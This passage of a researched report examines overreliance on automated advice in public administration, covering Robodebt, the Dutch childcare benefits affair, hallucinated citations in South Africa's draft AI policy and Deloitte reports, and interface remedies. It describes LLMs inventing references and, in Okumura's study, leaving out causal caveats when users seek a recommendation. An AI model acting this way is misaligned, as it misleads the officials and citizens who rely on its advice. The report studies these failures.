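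The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed both the algorithm's and the human expert's advice more often when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. Suppose a system has the same error rate for minority and majority claimants, and wrongly flags 100 honest people in each group. Caseworkers review every flag and accept 80 of the wrong flags against minority claimants, but only 50 of those against majority claimants. The human review has then created a disparity that an audit of the software alone would miss.

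The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were not civil servants, so professional training could also explain the difference. Some of the civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal does explain the result, officials might become less alert as they forget it.

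### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used division rather than AI to look for welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

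An example with invented benefit rates shows what went wrong. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, a total of 26,000 dollars, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, as if she had earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100, she would appear to have been overpaid 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, giving her a debt of 5,850 dollars that she does not owe. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

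Before the scheme, compliance officers usually asked employers for payslips when a recipient's own records didn't settle the matter. The Department of Human Services dropped that step and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the annual total, the system could raise a debt from the average.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its report describes several people who could have stopped the scheme:

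- Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.
- Compliance officers saw wrong debts in their daily work. One of them, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers, who did not stop the scheme.
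- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled his office.
- Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled from 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have brought the argument to a higher level, and went on using the method for everyone else.
- An outside law firm wrote in a 2018 draft that the scheme was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised.

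The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was not valid. According to the judge who approved a later settlement, the government had claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people under the scheme.

This is hard to attribute to automation bias, because the officials in charge had been warned in writing and the scheme promised budget savings of more than a billion dollars. Proper review would have used up much of those savings. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. If each had taken half an hour to check, the department would have needed some 270 full-time staff for that task alone.

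### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit to parents in advance, and parents covered part of the childcare cost themselves. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model that learned from past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory.

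Formally, this was advice with human oversight, since the model selected files and a person decided. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who checked a flagged file did not learn why the model had flagged it. A caseworker then can't tell whether the score reflects a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. She may reasonably assume that something is wrong with the file, and if she looks hard enough for a fault, such as a missing signature, she may well find one.

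The repayment demands that followed did more damage than the score. If parents could not account for a small part of what they should have paid, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received 10,000 euros and could not prove a contribution of 200 might have to pay back all 10,000. This practice came from a strict reading of the law, not from a model's recommendation.

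Parents also came under suspicion in ways that didn't involve the model. A fraud team targeted groups of parents because they had used a childcare agency it suspected, and it stopped their payments before it had evidence against each family. Accounts that blame "the algorithm" for the whole affair therefore overstate its role.

The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed several institutions. Parliament had passed a harsh law that left little room for individual circumstances. Ministers wanted visible action against fraud, and the tax authority did not listen to complaints. The country's highest administrative court could have required repayments in proportion to the error, but accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one large group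 of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### A caseworker's mistake or an institution's choice

One way to separate overtrust by staff from failures of the institution is to ask what would have changed if every caseworker had known exactly how accurate the system was. In Australia, very little would have changed, because no caseworker examined most of the debts before they went out, and staff who saw that debts were wrong lacked the power to stop them. In the Netherlands, it might have helped somewhat, because staff who knew that a high score proved nothing might have approached the files with a more open mind. They would still have had to apply the rule on repayments.

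An office that removes the step where anyone could reject wrong advice is better described as delegating the decision than as overrelying on the system. Its leaders may also overtrust the system, which could be why they removed review. But they may instead know that it makes mistakes and decide that the savings are worth it, or that claimants will sort the mistakes out. The Australian record seems closer to this second case.

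This distinction affects how much reassurance readers should take from experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no extra deference to algorithms among officials, but their participants had a prediction, other evidence that contradicted it and the freedom to choose. People who received Robodebt letters did not have their cases reviewed by an official in that position, and would have been better off if they had.

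### Six references in a draft policy

South Africa's draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy had at least six false references among its 67, even though many people handle policy drafts. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026. The government published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond.

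Tyronne McCrindle, who works with the campaign group Article One, wrote to the minister to ask for more time to comment on the draft. He then heard that one of the academic journals in its reference list was fictitious, as he recounts in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*. He checked the list himself and found six sources that seemed invented. The news outlet News24 published the story, and on 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 12 June.

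Some references in South Africa's draft AI policy named journals that don't exist. Others named real journals that had never published the cited articles, according to a cyber-law lecturer writing in allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI*. She adds that the list attributed nonexistent work to respected authors, so the draft seemed to rest on African scholarship that nobody had written. These are typical LLM errors. Malatsi called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

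Malatsi's department learned of the false citations from the press. iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* quotes him as blaming "a massive oversight and a non-disclosure around the use of AI". He said there were at most six false references, while McCrindle had written that there were at least six.

In September Malatsi explained why his own office had missed them. He said in Daily Maverick's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) that it had given the department robust feedback on the substance from the first draft onward, but "we didn't interrogate the bibliography". He had assumed that nobody acting honestly would rely on AI without declaring it.

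If that is right, Malatsi did not overtrust an AI system, because he didn't know anyone had used one. He trusted his staff, much as Judge Neals did when an intern's ChatGPT research ended up in a ruling. Leaving citations to staff used to be sensible. A minister's time is better spent judging whether a policy is wise than checking volume numbers, and before LLMs a civil servant had little reason to invent a journal article.

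Checking the references would have taken little time, though. If six of 67 references are false, someone who looks up five at random has a 38 percent chance of finding at least one false reference. With ten, the chance is 64 percent, and with 20 it is 89 percent. Looking up all 67 might take one person a day or two, which would cost a small fraction of what the consequences did.

### What the false references cost, and what they prove

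The department suspended two officials while it investigated, and appointed an expert panel to authenticate the references and guide a new draft. Officials had told Parliament that the redraft would reach Cabinet in November 2026, with January 2027 as a fallback date for consultation. According to iAfrica, Malatsi then moved the target to March 2027, and the World Bank left South Africa off a map of countries with a national AI strategy because of the withdrawal. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November the officials working on the redraft told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them on it.

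Malatsi says that relying on AI is "only unethical when it's not declared". Declaring it would probably have helped here, because a reviewer who knows that an LLM produced a reference list has a reason to check it. But a false reference misleads readers just as much when the drafter has declared using an LLM. Disclosure also depends on people being willing to admit that they used AI. iAfrica cites UNESCO-backed research in which about 58 percent of South African content creators used generative AI and only 33 percent consistently disclosed it. Civil servants may be more forthcoming, although a department that suspends people over AI use gives them some reason to hide it.

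A second South African case raised the question of whether false references affect the policy itself. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that the Department of Home Affairs had suspended two of its own officials days earlier over a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which Cabinet had also approved. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports more than 100 fabricated references in the white paper. They appeared only in a separate list at the end, and the text didn't cite them, so the department argued that they did not materially affect its proposals.

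That may well be true, but it's an awkward defence. If the proposals don't depend on the list, the list was there to make the document look researched, and readers still don't know what evidence the proposals do depend on. The draft AI policy raises similar doubts. Somebody may have written the text and then asked a chatbot for references to support it, or the chatbot may have produced both. McCrindle thinks the false sources strongly suggest an LLM helped draft the policy, though they can't prove it on their own.

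Consultants have sold governments reports that cite nonexistent sources. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars after Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in its review of a computer system that penalises jobseekers. The review cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in the case that ended Robodebt. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The government department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

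The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a plan to staff its health service. In November 2025, a local news outlet, The Independent, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte said that it stood by the recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. The recommendations could still be sound, but a government can't easily confirm this, because it buys such a report partly to get research that it would struggle to do itself.

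### Correlation in the form of advice

A false reference is easy to expose because anyone can look for the article, but it takes more work to see that a real finding doesn't support the advice someone has drawn from it.

Suppose a ministry learns that towns with youth clubs have 20 percent less juvenile crime than towns without them. The clubs may prevent crime, or richer towns may both have less crime and be able to afford clubs, in which case paying for clubs in poor towns might achieve little. An official could ask a chatbot how to interpret the figures, or she could ask how to present a youth club programme to the minister. The evidence is equally weak in both cases, but the chatbot is more likely to make a confident case for the programme in response to the second request.

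Okumura (2026) tested this with business decisions in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. He defines causal caution as the tendency to withhold a causal judgement when the evidence can't support one, and to explain why. He wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI, each with a correlation that something other than the AI could explain. In one, adopters had cut their labour costs by an average of 15 percent, but their size or industry could account for that.

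Okumura gave every scenario in two forms to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The academic form asked the model to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships. The practical form asked for advice on a management decision that could go before a meeting. With ten trials of each, there were 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored them from 0 to 3:

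- 0 for an answer that treats the correlation as causal
- 1 for a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully"
- 2 for an answer that names a specific alternative explanation
- 3 for an answer that also explains what would settle the matter, such as a control group

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as cautious. By that standard, 235 of the 240 academic answers were cautious, but only 35 of the 240 practical ones were. The share of practical answers that were cautious ranged from 6.7 percent for Gemini to 18.3 percent for Opus, and the differences between models could be due to chance.

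Of the 35 cautious practical answers, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user had more or less decided and wanted help with a proposal or an explanation, and only one of 200 answers named another possible cause. Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and because only one scenario asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, he can't rule out that its subject made the difference, though the contrast is very large.

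In a second experiment, Okumura followed each practical answer by asking the model once to reconsider the judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. Cautious answers rose from 33 to 219 out of 240, so the models could produce the objections but had usually left them out. He attributes this to a conflict between helpfulness and honesty, in which training to be helpful outweighs honesty when a user wants a recommendation.

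His experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The academic question and the follow-up both included an instruction to think about causal relationships, but the practical question did not, so the models may discuss causation only when someone asks them to. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a practical question that also mentions causation from the start. The experiment also didn't compare the models with people, and a junior consultant whose client wants to know how to explain a plan effectively might leave out the caveats too.

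The study is small in other ways. Its six scenarios all concern AI in companies, not public policy, and the prompts were all in Japanese. Okumura checked the automatic scores himself on 50 answers, all from one model in the practical condition, and agreed with 90 percent of them. Many answers that failed his test also contained a general reservation, so the results don't mean that the models asserted causation every time. They do suggest that an official who asks for help with a proposal without mentioning causation will rarely hear the specific reason why it might not work, and such an official is also the least likely to look for that reason.

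### Trade-offs that nobody announced

Most policies make someone worse off even when the facts are settled, and automated advice can determine who that is without making that choice explicit. For example, a benefits office that uses a risk model has to choose how many claims to investigate. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. If the office investigates the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, it catches 150 frauds and investigates 850 honest families. If it investigates 3,000, it catches 240 frauds and investigates 2,760 honest families. The stricter policy catches 90 more frauds but subjects 1,910 more honest families to an investigation, about 21 for each extra fraud.

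Statistics cannot settle whether that is worthwhile. It depends on how much money is at stake, what an investigation does to a family and how much unfairness a society will accept to punish cheats. An LLM that recommends the 3,000 as "a balanced approach" in effect treats the harm to 21 families as acceptable. The researchers in the Dane County bail trial stated how bad needless cash bail would have to be to change their conclusion, and a policy brief could include a similar threshold.

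LLMs may make such choices in ways users wouldn't expect. In the kidney experiment, for example, some models let one fact override all the others. The experiment used artificial medical cases, so it doesn't show how often policy advice has the same defect, but a minister who saw only the final recommendation couldn't detect it.

Human advisers also do this. Civil servants choose which options to put in front of a minister, and consultants know which answer the client hopes for. But a minister can learn her officials' leanings, and when a finance ministry's brief proposes a budget cut, the affected department will usually object. If both departments draft with the same model, they may make the same assumption, and neither will object to it. However, it takes little effort to ask an LLM who loses under each option, or to have it argue for the option it rejected. Okumura's follow-up request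 suggests that such questions can reveal much that the first answer omitted.

### Ministers and legislators who ask chatbots

Some politicians use chatbots openly. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat fairly often. He said he used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

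Kristersson described a fairly cautious use of AI that did not involve delegating decisions to it. A leader surrounded by people who depend on his favour may find it useful to ask for the opposite case, and asking a model for counterarguments prompts it to disagree. However, nobody outside Kristersson's office can tell how much the answers affected his decisions, and he may not have known either, just as the participants in the trolley experiments did not.

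In 2025, *New Scientist* learned through a freedom of information request that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why the country's small businesses had been so slow to adopt AI. An LLM can list many plausible causes whether or not anyone has tested them. Its answer could save officials time by suggesting what to investigate, but it would deserve little weight as an explanation of the slow adoption.

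In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and didn't tell his 35 colleagues where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. Rosário chose the bill's aim himself and delegated only the drafting. But his colleagues were voting on the wording as well, and they had no special reason to check whether an LLM had added something nobody had asked for.

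Supporters mostly claim that such tools save time. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product and found no robust evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive.

The British government has better evidence for a narrower task, sorting responses to public consultations. It tried its tool Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool and officials identified nearly identical themes. Officials could check the tool's results against the responses, which is far easier than checking advice about what the policy should be.

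## Interface designs and training that reduce overreliance

People usually decide better with an AI system's advice than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. Reader A in the hundred files showed the same pattern.

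The losses came from decision tasks (−0.27), where people choose among fixed options, as judges and caseworkers mostly do. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

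Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and finds similar results, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the comparison with the better of the two. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the studies were almost all new, and people working with newer AI evidently still did worse than the better of the two alone.

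A court can't simply leave its decisions to whichever performs better, the judge or the AI, so an improvement over the unaided judge is still useful. The remedies below try to improve the decisions people make with AI by helping them reject wrong advice.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever an AI suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI, right three times in four, suggested a swap. One version made people choose before they saw the suggestion, a second made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

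When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation right away followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8 to 27 percent. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

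Across all questions, though, people found the ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from about 72 to 67 percent, as people became more resistant to good advice as well as bad.

The experiment found no significant difference between the three versions, so it gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple pause. The mock-defendant experiments also found that people who judged first often then moved towards the AI's wrong assessment.

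Forcing also reduces goodwill toward the system. Participants who did well against wrong advice tended to trust and like the system less. An office that chooses software by staff preference could easily pick the version that misleads staff most. Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. It did on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but people who do and don't enjoy hard thinking gained about equally on finding the ingredient to remove.

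### Explanations that save work

Explanations meant to help people spot an AI's faulty reasoning can instead make its advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Showing people the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage was enough to improve accuracy on the beer reviews, where they reached 89 percent, compared with 84 for the AI alone and 82 for people alone.

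Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not further improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the law school questions when the AI was wrong. For the law school questions, one of the researchers had written a plausible argument for every wrong option, similar to what an LLM produces when it is wrong. Also showing an argument for the second-ranked answer made people less likely to agree with the AI when the AI's confidence was low, but did not raise their overall accuracy.

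Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think such results occur because people won't check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For half of the 340 participants, it also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

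In the small and medium mazes, drawing the route did not notably change overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. In further experiments, people overrelied less when the explanation was easier to follow and when they were paid more for a correct answer.

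Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error, which isn't true of most official work. A legal argument can be coherent and still rest on a case that doesn't exist. A judge can't tell from a list of the factors that raised a defendant's score that the formula gives one of them too much weight, but she can spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else if the criminal record is on the same page. So the useful explanations for a judge or caseworker are probably those she can compare with something outside the system.

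The pooled evidence does not clearly show that explanations reduce overreliance. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more, including blind trust, will produce such gains. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance and can increase it.

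### Doubt and sources

People rely more on a chatbot's answer when it sounds sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4 percent after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". Small differences in wording also mattered, with a rate of 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the rates are multiples of 4 percent, so each is probably based on few responses, but the difference between doubt and certainty is far too large to be due to chance.

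This lets developers strongly influence how much people rely on a model, but it helps only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong. A model that hedged everything would make people discard its good answers too. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expressions of uncertainty in an LLM's answers reduced overreliance. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the LLM showed sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The effect of sources fits the maze result, since a link can make an answer easy to check if the reader opens it.

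Marking individual words as doubtful works less well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 online workers to answer two questions from the law school admission test and estimate the contents of two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random. Participants got either plain advice, advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's least certain words in red or pink, or reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

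| Advice on the law school questions | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 110 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% | 127 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 121 |

Someone who switched at random would have a sum of 100. Highlighting barely raised the sum, so it mostly made people more reluctant to follow any advice. This is unsurprising because the colours showed how predictable each word was to the model. Words in a true statement can be hard to predict when there are several ways to phrase it, and a false statement can be made up of highly predictable words.

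Leaving the answer unstated had a larger downside in the jar task, where people had to finish the calculation themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, people rejected bad advice more often (43 percent of the time, up from 15 percent) but used good advice less often (67 percent, down from 91 percent). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question. None of the changes made final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

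On the law school questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. This matters for any office that tells staff to double-check when they feel unsure, because participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed another look.

### Warnings

The reminder to verify did best on the law school questions, and it is free to add. But the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04) in an experiment with dozens of comparisons, and there was no similar improvement on the jar task. Participants also saw the reminder at most four times. A caseworker who saw it under every answer for a year would presumably stop reading it, just as people stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

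Other evidence on warnings is mixed. In Vicente and Matute's follow-up to the tissue-image experiments, warnings reduced errors but did not eliminate them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help people tell the bad ones from the good. The warnings that Wisconsin's judges get about COMPAS have the same problem.

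### Practice with errors

Training can expose people to an automated aid's errors. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a small laboratory experiment on this approach, using a simulated industrial process. Trainees who experienced rare failures of the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but the training did not eliminate overreliance.

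Training people on examples with planted errors is a promising way to reduce overreliance on LLM advice about points that have a right answer. A court could give new clerks ten draft orders, two of them with invented citations, and show them afterwards what they missed. Too many bad drafts could produce algorithm aversion, where clerks reject even good advice. A course for judges in Pakistan also taught them to check AI output, but the trial of the course didn't measure its effect on overreliance.

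Risk scores are harder to practise on because one outcome doesn't show whether a score was wrong. A defendant with a low score still has some chance of being rearrested. Judges could learn from examples how often people with each score are rearrested, which would correct overtrust in the scores overall. But they would not learn to recognise which individual scores are wrong, unless the error is factual, such as a wrong date of birth.

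### Having to explain the decision

Accountability can make people less likely to agree carelessly with automated advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors from automation bias than people who were not accountable for either. Similarly, people checked the maze AI more carefully when they were paid more for correct answers.

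The effect of accountability in an office will depend on what people are accountable for. Someone accountable for outcomes may follow the advice to protect themselves from blame, as bail judges facing re-election seem to have done. Someone accountable for process has to explain what they checked and how they weighed it, whatever the outcome.

Rules can also unintentionally encourage people to follow a recommendation, as Kentucky's did by requiring judges to give reasons only when they departed from it. Requiring one line of reasons for every decision would remove that incentive but take some time. Staff might also paste a stock phrase into every file or ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

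### Fewer wrong acceptances, same number of mistakes

Most of these remedies make people follow advice less often, and whether that reduces errors depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose highlighting uncertain words changed reader A's behaviour in the hundred files as much as it changed behaviour on the law school questions. She would follow wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and right advice 14 points less often. Among the files where she and the AI disagree, she is right in 10 and the AI is right in 20, so she would keep about two more of her own right answers and lose about three of the AI's. Her score would fall from 77 to 76.

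If she had been right in 20 of those disagreements and the AI in 10, the same remedy would have helped her get about two more files right. Before an office tells staff to be more sceptical, it therefore needs to know whether staff or the system is usually right when they disagree. In the city where most bail judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, a remedy that produced more overrides would probably have made decisions worse.

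But equal numbers of errors don't always do equal harm. A lawyer who wrongly accepts an invented case can lose her client's lawsuit, while wrongly rejecting a genuine one loses her an argument or half an hour. A remedy that makes lawyers too suspicious of citations is therefore well worth having. The choice is harder in bail decisions, because a recommendation can be wrong in either direction, and a judge who is more suspicious of advice to release will jail people who would have caused no trouble.

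Few experiments avoid this trade-off. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 and list seven as having a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. Some of the negative results concern conditions that are not proposed remedies, such as a harder task. Cognitive forcing and asking for a second opinion are among the conditions with a positive effect, and displays of the AI's uncertainty are among those with no explicit effect.

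### What fits into a few minutes

A judge with 40 bail hearings in a day would lose 20 minutes to a 30-second delay on each score. It could be quicker for staff to hold back each score until she has noted a provisional decision, which takes seconds if she has already read the file. Courts that attach scores to the reports judges read first, as Wisconsin did with COMPAS, would have to stop. Experiments with lay people suggest that deciding first might not improve her final decisions, but it would at least ensure that she had formed her own view before seeing the score.

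Showing the underlying record next to a score, or a direct link next to each legal claim, suits a short hearing because it reduces the work of checking. Most designs that force people to think before accepting advice add to that work. Long explanations and word-by-word highlighting are poorly suited, because a caseworker with five minutes has no time to study them and the evidence for them is weak. Practice on cases that include AI errors can be done in advance, though it may need repeating. Requiring a reason for every decision is practical if one line is enough.

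Ordinary software can do some checks without relying on a person's vigilance, such as whether each cited case exists or whether the convictions used to calculate a score match the court's records, and leave the judgement to the official. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was not statistically significant. The 2026 update links a division of labour to better results, but this doesn't establish that the division caused them.

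The evidence for most of these remedies comes from online workers, not from people who make high-stakes decisions in their jobs. Online workers tested the forcing designs, the explanations, the highlighted words and the reminder on tasks involving meals, mazes, reviews and exam questions. In the 2026 update, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from them may not carry over to professionals. Judges have more knowledge to check advice with and more reason to care, but they also have other cases waiting and years to get used to a warning.

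Regardless of those experiments, deciding first lets an office measure how advice affects its staff's decisions. If the software records the provisional decision, the advice and the final decision, the office can see how often staff change their minds and in which direction. It can then check a sample of those cases for factual errors to find out whether staff are following too much advice or too little.

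## Legal duties of human oversight

Most laws on automated advice rely on a person who can review a system's output and reject it. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build such systems and the offices that use them, while court rules apply to judges and lawyers. Few of these rules require anyone to show that the person's review catches mistakes.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of the harm they could do to people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended up to July 2026, a reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop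 the system.

The person overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware that people may accept its output too readily or without thinking, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The Act stresses this duty for systems that advise human decision-makers, so it is relevant to a judge using a risk score or a caseworker reviewing a flagged file.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable human reviewers to remain aware that they may rely too much on an AI system's output. A provider might do this with a warning and some training material, but the article doesn't require evidence that reviewers then accept fewer wrong outputs. General warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

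Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the office that uses the system decides how many files each reviewer gets, how much time they have, and whether they read each file before seeing the AI's advice. Article 26 requires that office to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might interpret "support" to include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

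Neither article puts a duty on the reviewer herself. If she approves a wrong output, any personal consequences will come from her employer's rules or, for a judge, from the law that governs judges.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for advice to courts. If each of the two reviewers accepts 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9 percent. The second reviewer adds much less if both are misled by the same blurry resemblance.

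### Which court systems the Act covers, and when

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. In the administration of justice, it covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Other entries cover systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. According to the Act's introductory recitals, purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk, and a human must make the final decision in a court.

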